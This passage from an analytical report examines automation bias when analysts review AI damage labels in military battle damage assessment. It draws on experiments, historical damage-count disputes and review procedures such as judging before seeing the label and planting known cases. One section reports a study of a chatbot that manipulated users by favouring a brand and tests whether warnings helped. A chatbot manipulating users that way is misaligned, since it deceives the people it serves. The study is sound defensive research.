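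*Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) reports the French experiment, which compared 37 student military pilots with 37 operational pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons. The task was a simulated close air support mission, an attack on a ground target near friendly troops. Participants saw two satellite images of different places, both matching the description of the target. One came from a soldier guiding the aircraft from the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. A label gave each source's reliability as 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent. Participants had five seconds to choose between the images, and they did this 64 times.

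| Source with the higher stated reliability | Students choosing the soldier's image | Operational aircrew choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| The soldier | 76% | 89% |
| Neither | 60% | 71% |
| The AI | 37% | 28% |

Both groups usually chose the more reliable source, and the operational aircrew did so more consistently. When the sources were equally reliable, the aircrew clearly preferred the soldier. Marchand and colleagues had expected the reverse, because some earlier research suggested that older and more experienced people were more vulnerable to automation bias. The students' 60 per cent and the difference between the groups (*p* = 0.08) could both be due to chance.

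Preferring the human is a problem only when the AI is better. Even then, the operational aircrew chose the soldier's image 28 per cent of the time. If analysts behave the same way, a BDA reviewer might choose a colleague's assessment over a label from software with a better record.

The study can't show why the aircrew behaved as they did. They were on average 14 years older than the students and had flown real missions of this kind. They may have preferred a familiar kind of partner to an imaginary drone. Not all military personnel share this preference. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human adviser (6.1 per cent of the time) as for an AI one (6.5 per cent).

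The experiment measures which source people believe when they have to choose one, not whether they can detect errors. The researchers matched the images so that neither looked more convincing, so participants had nothing to check and could not reject both. A BDA reviewer can usually examine the shelter as well as decide which source to believe.

### Labels that made no difference

Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers, most in their third year, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The trainees watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each and controlled a remote weapon with a mouse. In each scene, a stranger carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone, appeared near friendly troops. The rules allowed the trainees to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

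Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that people will pay attention to its output.

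The study could have missed a modest effect. Its 81 trainees made 972 decisions. If a third of those came with wrong labels and a third with none, and trainees decided correctly about 80 per cent of the time, the comparison between wrong labels and no labels would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, before accounting for each trainee making several decisions.

The result still suggests that labels matter least when people can easily see what is being labelled. A rifle is fairly easy to recognise in a film, so the label "rifle" adds little. The inside of a bombed shelter cannot be seen from above, and the earlier radar experiments found that an aid's reputation and stated confidence had more influence when images were poor. Reviewers might therefore ignore a wrong label on a collapsed warehouse but accept one on a shelter with a small hole in its roof.

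### What officers say about trust

Other studies survey military personnel about AI without testing how they use it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imagined system at once to find which ones affect people's answers. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

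Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members weighed similar considerations for AI partners on the battlefield: the machine's technical specifications, its expected effectiveness, and the regulation governing it. Overall, they doubted the merits of fighting alongside such machines in a war with a major power.

These answers could help a force decide what to tell analysts about new software, but they are weak evidence about how analysts review, because stated trust and reliance can differ. Lushenko's own research points to such a gap, since the title of Lushenko (2023) indicates that US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies they don't trust. At West Point, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the Army aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used automation.

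*Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, provides some evidence to the contrary. In a simulated command-and-control task, people who trusted the automation more also used it more. A heavier workload seemed to weaken that link. If so, trust would predict use least well on the busiest days of a campaign, when review matters most.

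### An experiment on serving analysts

To test the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign serving imagery analysts to take a course now or later. Both groups would review the same damage labels before and after the first group's course. Repeating the review some months later would show whether any improvement lasted. Comparing volunteers who took a course with analysts who did not would repeat the weakness of the West Point study.

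The researchers should first measure each analyst's skill without the software, on perhaps 100 images instead of five. For an analyst who is right 75 per cent of the time, luck would then move the score by about four percentage points instead of 19. The images could show the same inspected targets as the tests proposed earlier, and the software should be about as accurate as the version the analysts will use.

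Researchers can't assign years of experience at random, but they could compare junior and senior analysts with similar unaided scores and include civilian analysts who map disaster damage. If military analysts reviewed labels no better than equally skilled civilians, that would count against the idea that military training in general protects people from over-reliance.

For each label, the researchers should record whether the analyst would have been right alone, whether the software was right, and what the analyst finally decided. A separate group could supply the unaided judgements, as in the test with planted errors. To measure omission errors, the study also needs targets that the software failed to flag.

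Such a study would need more analysts than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose 60 analysts each review 150 labels, one in ten of them wrong, and half the analysts have had the training. Each group sees 450 wrong labels. If the trained group catches 50 per cent and the other group 40, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points, assuming analysts within each group are equally good at catching errors. If differences between analysts account for a tenth of the variation in the results, the margin grows to about 10 points, and researchers could no longer tell a real improvement from chance. Getting the margin back to 6.5 points would take about 144 analysts, though comparing each analyst's results before and after training should reduce that number.

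## Can analysts learn the machine's error rate when the truth arrives late?

Researchers running an experiment know the right answers and can score an analyst the same day, but in a war, better evidence about a target may take weeks to arrive, and for many targets it never does. Analysts need that evidence to learn where the software goes wrong and calibrate their trust in it. Four past disputes show how late and incomplete the evidence can be. None was about labels made by software, but anyone checking such labels would have had to wait for the same evidence.

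### Iraqi tanks in 1991

US commanders wanted air strikes to destroy about half of Iraq's heavy equipment in and around Kuwait before they sent in ground troops, so they needed a running count of losses. Central Command based its count largely on pilots' reports and cockpit video, while the CIA relied on satellite images. Two days before the ground attack, the Los Angeles Times' *CIA’s Iraqi Damage Estimate Is Lower* reported that the CIA estimated tank and artillery losses at 10 to 15 per cent and the Pentagon at 35 per cent. By the next day, Central Command had counted 1,688 destroyed tanks and the CIA 524.

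Pilots tend to overstate their kills, but images can understate them, because a guided bomb may wreck a tank and leave only a small hole. Iraqi troops also put burning oil cans on intact tanks to fake damage. According to *The Dragon Lady Meets the Challenge*, an Air Force history of the U-2 spy plane, the Air Force owned only two of the one type of U-2 camera that could tell these fires from burning tanks, and it could do so only when pointed straight down.

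The Army tried to correct for the pilots' exaggeration. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways*, the Army first accepted 75 per cent of the kills that A-10 attack aircraft pilots claimed, then cut this to a third after CIA officials complained. A reviewer could discount unreliable software in the same way, but the Army had no true count to calculate the right discount from.

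Analysts later used aerial photographs to count the armour that three divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, had lost before the ground war:

| Three Republican Guard divisions | Central Command's estimate | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 388 | 166 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 142 | 203 |
| Total | 530 | 369 |

Central Command had more than doubled the number of tanks, partly by counting some wrecked carriers as tanks. Its total was less far out.

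The ground campaign only partly settled the dispute, although Just Security says that it settled it. Photographs from 1 March showed that Iraq had lost 2,633 tanks since mid-January, but not how many of them aircraft had destroyed before the ground attack. A rough later estimate is 1,400, which would make Central Command's figure about 300 too high and the CIA's nearly 900 too low. Central Command had also overestimated the number of tanks Iraq started with by about 800. The two errors cancelled out, making its figure of 39 per cent destroyed roughly right, so anyone who checked only the percentage would have concluded that the count was sound.

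The House Armed Services Committee published its study of the Guard divisions in August 1993, two and a half years after the war. Even then the correction didn't reach everyone. Defense.info's *The Fog of War Never Lifts* (2025), an opinion piece that blames image analysts for undercounting, still says that US forces destroyed 3,700 of 4,280 Iraqi tanks, although Iraq had only about 3,475 in the area.

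### Kosovo in 1999

When NATO's air campaign against Serbian forces in Kosovo ended in June 1999, the Pentagon gave a tentative estimate of 120 tanks hit. Hansard's *HC Deb 19 October 1999 vol 336 c417W* (1999), the British parliamentary record, dates the public release of NATO's revised assessment to 16 September, about three months later. That assessment put the number at 93. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* says the revision took 200 people nine weeks, working around the clock. Associated Press (1999) reported that some of the original targets were decoys and others were the same target hit several times.

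The figure of 93 destroyed tanks combined 26 that investigators found evidence of when they visited the strike sites and 67 that they accepted on the basis of "multiple sources", The Independent reported. They thought another 60 strikes had probably succeeded but could not confirm them.

In 2000, The Independent's *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* summarised an internal Air Force document, obtained by Newsweek, that listed 58 accurate strikes on tanks and other equipment, against 744 that NATO had "confirmed". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) replied that the document was a working draft from one part of the investigation, and that this part covered only equipment the Serbs had left behind. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, but its objection is fair. If there is no wreck at a strike site, the bomb may have missed, or the Serbs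 may have towed the tank away.

These results give very different scores for the June estimate. If each later finding matches one of the 120 claimed hits, 22 per cent of the claims were right by the count of wrecks and 78 per cent by NATO's standard. Adding the 60 probable strikes to NATO's count gives 153, more than the Pentagon originally claimed.

### Iran in 2025 and Syria

On 22 June 2025, US aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Within hours, President Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. A few days later, the press obtained the Defense Intelligence Agency's first assessment. The agency had concluded, with low confidence, that the most heavily fortified sites were structurally intact and that Iran had moved its enriched uranium. The CIA's director then said the programme was "severely damaged", and the director of national intelligence said the sites would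 take years to rebuild. That weekend, reports of intercepted Iranian communications suggested that the damage was less than Iran had expected.

Some of these statements are about different things. An underground hall can be structurally intact but useless without power, and a wrecked hall matters less if the uranium is no longer there. According to Just Security, officials who cited new intelligence did not disclose how good the sources' access was or whether anyone had corroborated them. None of the statements is a substitute for inspecting the halls, so an analyst could not use them to determine whether the first assessment was right. A new campaign against Iran began eight months later, which would have made the original damage harder to assess at any site it hit again.

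In Syria, the first images often led coalition teams to assess the building correctly but misjudge who was inside. Drone footage showed successful hits on Islamic State targets, and teams working from overhead images reported few civilian casualties, but local people later reported many more. Internal reviews confirmed some of these deaths, but the military acknowledged others only years later, under pressure from journalists and campaign groups. Just Security does not give the number of cases, so its account shows that the error recurred but not how common it was. A damage label could be correct for every one of these strikes without indicating that civilians had died.

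### Three ways feedback misleads

Analysts do get some feedback sooner, but it can give them the wrong idea of how reliable the software is.

Analysts tend to check the labels they already doubt, which distorts the error rate they see. In the earlier example, the software labelled 675 targets "destroyed" and was wrong about 45. Suppose the reviewer orders another image of the 75 most doubtful ones and finds 30 errors. The software seems to be wrong 40 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 6.7 per cent. The other 15 errors are among the 600 labels that nobody doubted, so the reviewer never learns what kind of mistake looks convincing.

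Commanders can cause the same problem by deciding what to photograph. In 1991, the air commanders chose not to "waste aircraft" on photographing targets they knew their crews had struck. Israeli officers said their force stopped assessing damage altogether for low-ranking targets in Gaza, and a force that does this gets hardly any feedback.

When developers retrain the software, they can also end up treating its past mistakes as correct answers. Suppose the reviewer of those 675 labels overturns 18 of the wrong ones and 19 of the right ones, as in the earlier example, and developers use the approved file to test the next model. They would choose a model that repeats the old labels over a perfect one. The first would match the file on 638 targets, or 94.5 per cent, while the perfect model would match it on only 629, or 93.2 per cent, because the file contains the 27 errors the reviewer accepted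 and the 19 the reviewer introduced.

Training the next model on the same file does the most harm when the accepted errors have something in common, such as shadows mistaken for holes. Scattered errors give the model no consistent pattern to learn.

The third mistake is to treat agreement between analyst and software as a measure of the software's accuracy. A reviewer who approves everything agrees with the software 100 per cent of the time, however bad it is. Even with a fairly careful reviewer, the agreement rate can hide a decline in accuracy. In the earlier example of a theatre with tougher targets, 120 of the software's 300 "destroyed" calls were wrong. A reviewer who still overturns 40 per cent of wrong calls and 3 per cent of right ones would approve about 247 of the 300. Agreement would fall from 94.5 to 82 per cent, while accuracy fell from 93 to 60 per cent.

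Agreement between two kinds of evidence can mislead too. During the first ten days of the 1991 air war, crews claimed to have destroyed several of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Launches then slowed, which seemed to confirm the claims. Investigators later found that the crews had hit decoys, trucks and other short-range missiles, and the House committee found no hard evidence that they had destroyed any launchers.

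### What thirty correct labels prove

Random checks avoid the first problem, but a few of them prove little. Suppose a force verifies 30 randomly chosen "destroyed" labels and finds no errors. If the software's true error rate is *e*, the chance of this result is:

(1 − *e*)³⁰

If 30 checks find no errors, the force can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the machine's error rate is below roughly 10 per cent. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in 30 checks is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. That chance rises to 5 per cent at an error rate of 9.5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

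| Random checks with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The software in the 675-label example, which is wrong 6.7 per cent of the time, would pass a 30-label check without an error about one time in eight.

For the commander whose threshold for a restrike was a 10 per cent chance of survival, 30 correct labels are just enough to support a general policy of moving on. A single error among the 30 would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 15 per cent, too high to support that policy at the same level of confidence. The limit also applies only to the mix of targets in the sample. If five of the 30 were hardened shelters, all labelled correctly, the software could still mislabel up to about 45 per cent of shelters. The US course for assessors covers seven types of target, so 30 checks of each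 would take 210 verified cases.

Verified cases are rarely a random sample because they come from places people could reach. After the 1991 war, the largest survey team on the ground examined 163 Iraqi tanks and estimated that air-delivered weapons had hit between 10 and 20 per cent of them. The team saw only the eastern part of the battlefield, and prisoners from some divisions further west said that air strikes had destroyed almost all their armour. The sample was more than five times as large as the one in the 30-label example, but it could not give a reliable rate for the whole army.

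Delay makes the result less useful even when the sample is good. At the 2026 average of 342 targets a day, a three-week wait means more than 7,000 further labels before the first result arrives. If developers have updated the software in the meantime, the result applies to a version no longer in use.

### Checking from outside in 2026

Journalists and researchers can sometimes check a military's damage claims with commercial satellite images. This became much harder during the war with Iran. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Planet Labs, a large American supplier, first delayed its images of the region by 96 hours and then by 14 days. On 4 April, according to Shakil (2026), the company said it would withhold them indefinitely at the US government's request. The policy covered images back to 9 March, and Planet expected it to last until the war ended. In a notice quoted by The Jerusalem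 Post (2026), Planet said the government had asked all suppliers to do this "voluntarily". Planet had said the 14-day delay was meant to keep adversaries from using its images to plan attacks.

TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) reports that news organisations said the change could seriously hamper their work. The Washington Post's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), which examined Iranian strikes on US bases, best illustrates the effects. Vantor, another large supplier, had also restricted its images, so the reporters started with 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media. They compared these with Planet's images where they could, and otherwise with coarser ones from the European satellite Sentinel-2.

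The comparison confirmed 109 of the images and was inconclusive for the other 19, which the reporters left out. They found no sign of manipulation. Where they had no sharp image of their own, they counted one damaged structure even if the Iranian image seemed to show several. They counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment in total, and called the count partial.

The method can establish a minimum amount of damage, but it is much weaker for estimating accuracy. A retired Marine colonel who reviewed the Iranian images for the Post called the attacks precise because he saw no stray craters. Iranian media had little reason to publish pictures of misses, so the lack of stray craters may partly reflect their choice of images.

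Outsiders checking US claims about targets in Iran faced the same shortage of sharp images. Sentinel-2's pixels are ten metres wide at best, so its images can show a burned warehouse but not a metre-wide hole in a shelter roof. The restrictions removed an outside check that had eventually exposed errors in Syria, though they did not necessarily affect military analysts, who have government satellites.

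### Where the delay can be short

Drones, repeat satellite passes and intercepted communications can reveal the actual damage sooner. This was already happening in 1991. From 4 February, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, F-16 pilots known as Killer Scouts flew over the same areas of desert every day, so they came to know the ground and could report damage more accurately. Crews of F-111F bombers also brought back video of their laser-guided bombs hitting tanks, but the Army agreed to count the kills only after several days of being shown the film.

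Even video left some doubt, because a hit does not always destroy the vehicle. A later study found 239 places where laser-guided bombs had landed among Republican Guard vehicles. The bombs had destroyed or badly damaged the vehicle in 44 per cent of cases and possibly damaged it in another 17 per cent. The Army had counted each F-111F claim as half a kill, close to the rate the study found.

How much a second look helps depends on whether the target's function is visible or audible from outside:

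| Target | Quick evidence that it still works | What remains uncertain without that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the open | It moves | Whether it is a wreck, a decoy or merely parked |
| Runway or bridge | Traffic resumes | Whether it is unusable or simply not in use |
| Air defence radar | It transmits again | Whether it is destroyed or switched off |
| Closed aircraft shelter | Fresh tow marks | Whether the aircraft inside survived |
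| Underground site | Intercepted orders to resume work | The condition of the halls |

The reply therefore holds best for vehicles in open country, runways, bridges and radars, and worst for underground sites. It hardly applies to people inside a building, because a repeat pass or a drone overhead may never show them. Intercepts can help with hidden targets, but the speakers may be misinformed or lying, and the Iranian communications in 2025 did not settle the argument.

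For every target in the table, evidence that arrives quickly is better at proving survival than destruction. It can therefore expose a wrong "destroyed" label, but only if someone keeps watching targets after they are reported destroyed.

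## Which review procedures reduce over-reliance?

Analysts may wait weeks to learn which labels were wrong, but a force can change its review procedures immediately. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. It concludes that explaining the AI's answer usually helps little, and that getting people to put more effort into checking the answer is more promising. Eleven of the experiments come from healthcare and none involve damage assessment, so the size of any effect in BDA is a guess.

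### Judging the image before seeing the label

In one procedure, the software hides its damage label until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. For example, a reviewer compares two images of a shelter and writes "probably intact" before seeing that the software labelled it "destroyed". The label can't influence the reviewer's first judgement, and a disagreement gives the reviewer a reason to look again.

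Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar procedures on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In some designs, its suggestion appeared immediately, with an explanation. In three others, participants had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it. The researchers call these three designs *cognitive forcing* because they push people to think before accepting advice.

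| Picking the right ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, although people with no AI still did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which people relied less on the AI's wrong answers but also less on its correct ones.

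That drawback would be greater in BDA, where a smaller share of labels is wrong. In the earlier example, the software made 675 "destroyed" calls, 45 of them wrong. If both shifts matched those in the meal experiment, reviewers would correct about nine more of the 45 wrong labels and wrongly change about 32 more of the 630 right ones. The commander would still benefit if leaving a working target alone were ten times as harmful as a restrike, but not if it were only twice as harmful.

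Doctors have had mixed results with this order. Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, in which seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall but made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who judged first tended to stick to their own answer or, when the AI agreed with them, to trust it too much afterwards.

People who answer first also need a good sense of when they might be wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58), after controlling for who was right. This helps if confident analysts are usually correct, but an analyst who is confidently wrong about the damage to a shelter would probably keep the error. The analysis covered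 only 27 people, and the researchers decided on it after collecting the data.

The time needed depends on how thorough the first look is. At the 20 minutes per target assumed earlier, a full unaided assessment would cancel the whole time saving. A one-minute look at all 675 targets would take about 11 hours, and a 30-second wait for each would take 5.6 hours. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between their three forcing designs, so the quicker ones are worth testing too.

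### Having to give a reason

A screen could also require the reviewer to type a reason before approving. The most recent evidence is discouraging, though it comes from conversations with chatbots. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, such as by favouring a particular brand. A separate program warned some participants whenever it detected manipulation.

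Participants followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations without warnings, 53.7 per cent with real-time warnings, and 63.0 per cent when they also had to write a response to each warning. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that writing helped. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

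For BDA, a useful reason for a label would name something visible, such as "rubble blocks both doors, no tow marks". Typing reasons for 675 labels would take 2.8 hours at 15 seconds each, and reviewers could soon fall back on a stock phrase such as "consistent with imagery". Asking for reasons only on doubtful labels would take less time and might keep the reasons more specific.

The simple warning did better, and a version of it could suit damage assessment software. The models that Guo and colleagues tested often misjudged buildings whose condition differed from their neighbours'. The software could warn the reviewer only about the labels on such buildings. It would have to use warnings sparingly, because people get used to them and stop noticing them.

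### Confidence scores and second candidates

Showing the software's confidence takes almost no reviewing time, but even a calibrated score helps only if reviewers notice it and know how to use it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who could see the AI's confidence followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while written explanations left their reliance largely unchanged. In the meal experiment, adding a line that stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure did not significantly improve on an explanation alone.

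A second possible procedure is to present the same uncertainty in words. The screen could show "destroyed, 0.40; major damage, 0.35" instead of just "destroyed". The software already calculates these figures, and naming two possibilities gives the reviewer something specific to compare.

The meal experiment suggests a limit to this idea. The AI always listed four possible replacements for the ingredient it estimated had the most carbohydrate, so when it picked the wrong ingredient, all four were for the wrong ingredient. Damage labels could have the same problem. If a misaligned building outline includes rubble from a neighbouring building, "destroyed" and "major damage" may both describe that rubble. A better second candidate would come from a different source, such as a model that uses only radar.

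### Explanations

Explanations can make over-reliance worse. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heat maps showing the areas behind the AI's suggestion. The heat maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heat maps encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Another study they reviewed found that explanations strengthened unwarranted trust.

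More detailed explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance. In a 2024 experiment on choosing job candidates, with 1,403 participants, complex explanations added to people's mental load and made the advice harder to assess. But a study of antidepressant prescribing found that very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. Romeo and Conti also report that offering several types of explanation did not significantly improve people's ability to detect wrong recommendations.

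The main evidence in favour of explanations comes from a series of experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them took less effort than solving the maze. By that standard, the damage label "Pattern consistent with structural collapse" is a poor explanation, because a reviewer can check it only by reassessing the building. If the label instead circled the supposed hole and showed the same patch of roof from the older image beside it, the reviewer could check it in seconds and could see if the hole was an old stain. But the circle might also keep the reviewer from noticing tow marks outside the doors, much as the heat maps narrowed the radiologists' search.

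### Planted cases and random audits

A force can add cases with known answers to reviewers' daily queue. Airport security already uses this method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The force could reuse the inspected targets from the test with planted errors, but as part of ordinary work. These cases would give reviewers prompt feedback, which real labels seldom provide, and make wrong labels more common in the queue.

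If reviewers check 675 calls a day at 53 seconds each, adding 50 planted labels, half of them wrong, would take about 44 more minutes. With only 25 wrong labels, one day's results would estimate the share of wrong labels the team catches to within about 19 percentage points. After 20 such days, the margin would be about four points, ignoring differences between reviewers.

None of the 35 experiments in Romeo and Conti's review seems to have tested planting mistakes for reviewers to find, but one suggests that timing matters. People who saw an AI system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first, though the second group underestimated what it could do. A new reviewer who sees many planted mistakes early on might therefore start overturning correct labels. The planted cases should include correct labels too, and someone must remove every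 planted case before the damage report reaches a commander.

In a random audit, someone with more time and better evidence checks a sample of real labels, including ones the software scored highly. This measures the software's current error rate, which planted cases can't do. Ten audits a day at 20 minutes each would take 3.3 hours daily and produce 300 checked labels in a month. If the auditor has only the original two images, though, the auditor will repeat any mistake those images tend to cause.

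The prospect of an audit may not make reviewers more careful. In a 2023 hiring experiment with 93 participants, stressing people's responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations, but telling them the AI could make errors led them to check more. Audits are probably most useful as a source of specific warnings, such as "last month the software misclassified nine damaged shelters as destroyed because of shadows".

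### A second reader

Double reading, in which two people judge each image, is standard in many breast screening programmes, and recent trials have used AI to decide which exams get a second reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in Sweden's MASAI trial, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk exams to one reader and high-risk exams to two. About 90 per cent of exams went to one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

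*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports results from a trial of 105,915 women. Reading with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading, and reduced reading work by 44.2 per cent without a significant rise in false positives. This is the strongest evidence for any procedure in this section because the trial was large and randomly assigned real cases. However, it tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much the second reader contributed.

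A second reader adds most when their judgement is independent. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, the radiologists could not see the AI's result when they gave their own opinion. In a large German study, by contrast, the case list showed the AI's verdict before anyone opened an image. The paper, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, reports that some radiologists read all the "normal" exams as a batch with the AI software, then switched to different software for the rest. A BDA worklist sorted by label would encourage the same habit.

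Suppose two BDA reviewers each catch 40 per cent of wrong labels and overturn 3 per cent of right ones, and a third person examines every label that either of them doubts. If their errors are independent, the third person receives 29 of the 45 wrong labels and 37 of the 630 right ones. At 4.4 minutes each, those 66 cases take about five hours, and the first stage takes twice as much reviewer time as with one reviewer. The second reviewer adds much less if both tend to make the same mistakes, such as misreading a shadow.

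### Practice without the aid

Reviewers could spend part of each week assessing targets with the software switched off, to preserve the skill they need to recognise a wrong label. The evidence that skill protects against over-reliance is fairly good. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which 210 nurses and doctors judged wounds with an AI's help. Those who did better at the start, and those with training in wound care, were less likely to agree with wrong recommendations. In a smaller study of loan decisions, giving 40 students knowledge of the subject made them rely less on wrong predictions.

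Neither study tested whether regular unaided practice keeps skill from fading, or how much practice is enough. Assessing three targets a week without the software would take a reviewer an hour. If the force chose targets whose condition it later established, it could also use this practice to measure how well each reviewer does alone. It needs that baseline to judge whether the software's labels help or hurt.

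### Two ways to spend ten hours

A team that can't check every call thoroughly has to choose between a quick look at all of them and a longer look at some. Suppose reviewers have ten hours for the 675 "destroyed" calls. They could spend about 53 seconds on each, or about 4.4 minutes on each of the 135 calls with the lowest confidence scores and leave the other 540 unchecked.

In this example, a brief review catches 40 per cent of the wrong labels it covers and a long review catches 70 per cent. These rates are invented, since nobody has published them for battle damage assessment. Longer reviews probably do help. In a 2023 experiment that Romeo and Conti review, people with less time for their final decision stayed closer to the AI's suggestion.

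Checking every call catches 40 per cent of the 45 errors, or 18. If *s* is the share of errors among the 135 least confident calls, the long reviews catch:

0.70 × 45 × *s*

This is more than 18 only when *s* is above 0.40/0.70, or 57 per cent, so at least 26 of the 45 errors would have to be among the least confident fifth of the calls.

The comparison changes when it includes correct labels that reviewers overturn. The table assumes reviewers overturn 3 per cent of the correct labels they check, whether the review is brief or long. As in the earlier tables, every overturned label leads to a restrike, which counts as a loss of 1, and leaving a working target alone counts as a loss of 10. Figures are rounded.

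| Use of the ten hours | Errors caught | Right labels overturned | Wrong labels afterwards | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 seconds on all 675 | 18 | 19 | 46 | 307 |
| 4.4 minutes on 135 that contain 20% of the errors | 6 | 4 | 42 | 397 |
| 4.4 minutes on 135 that contain 57% of the errors | 18 | 3 | 30 | 291 |
| 4.4 minutes on 135 that contain 80% of the errors | 25 | 3 | 23 | 226 |

The second row describes software whose scores are useless, so the 135 calls are in effect a random fifth. Even then, long reviews leave a slightly more accurate report, because reviewers have fewer correct labels to change by mistake. But they catch only six errors, which is bad for a commander worried about surviving fighters. For that commander, long reviews become the better choice once the 135 calls contain about 52 per cent of the errors.

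A force can estimate that share only by auditing some of the 540 confident calls.

### What the rules ask for

International texts mention automation bias but leave review procedures to each military. The training provision in the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI applies to people who use such systems or approve their use, so it can cover a BDA reviewer. The declaration is not legally binding, and the provision does not specify how much training is enough or call for measuring its effect.

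A United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons went a little further in a provisional text of May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, which called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detecting the bias would require something like planted cases or audits. But the group's subject is weapons, so software that only labels damage appears to fall outside its scope unless the labels feed directly into a system that attacks targets.

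Kahn and colleagues cite a 2023 U.S. Defense Department policy on human oversight of the use of force. Such a policy would cover a decision to strike a target again but not a decision to move on from it, as would Admiral Cooper's assurance about the strikes on Iran.

NGA's accreditation scheme for models could extend to damage assessment software, but public accounts don't mention a similar test for the people who review the output, or any training to help them resist automation bias.

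Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the clause does not apply to BDA.

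It would also be a weak model for a military rule. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty falls on the provider, while the bias also arises from the organisation using the system, such as from how it arranges work. They add that bias will be hard to prove in a particular case when nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been, which is an unusually serious problem in BDA. A rule requiring a force to plant known cases and record its reviewers' catch rate would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could check the records without knowing the true state of every target.

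### Whether the checks use up the time saved

All of these measures take time, and the reason for using the software was to save time. The most demanding version of judging first, in which analysts assess every target fully before they see the label, would remove that saving, but the other measures would keep most of it. At 20 minutes each, assessing the 675 targets from scratch would take 225 hours. Ten hours of review, plus 50 planted cases, ten audits and a written reason for each of the 135 least confident calls, would take about 15 hours in total. Adding an independent second reader for those 135 calls would bring the total to about 25 hours, a ninth of the original work.

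These totals assume that a review of a few minutes or less is good enough. Large screening programmes have measured smaller savings. MASAI cut reading work by 44 per cent and Denmark's programme cut it by 33.5 per cent, both while finding more cancers. Cutting the time per target from 20 minutes to two is a 90 per cent reduction, and no comparable trial supports one that large. If BDA could safely save only as much as MASAI did, the Iran campaign's average day of 342 targets would need about 64 hours of analysts' time, or eight people, compared with 15 for full assessment and two for two-minute reviews.

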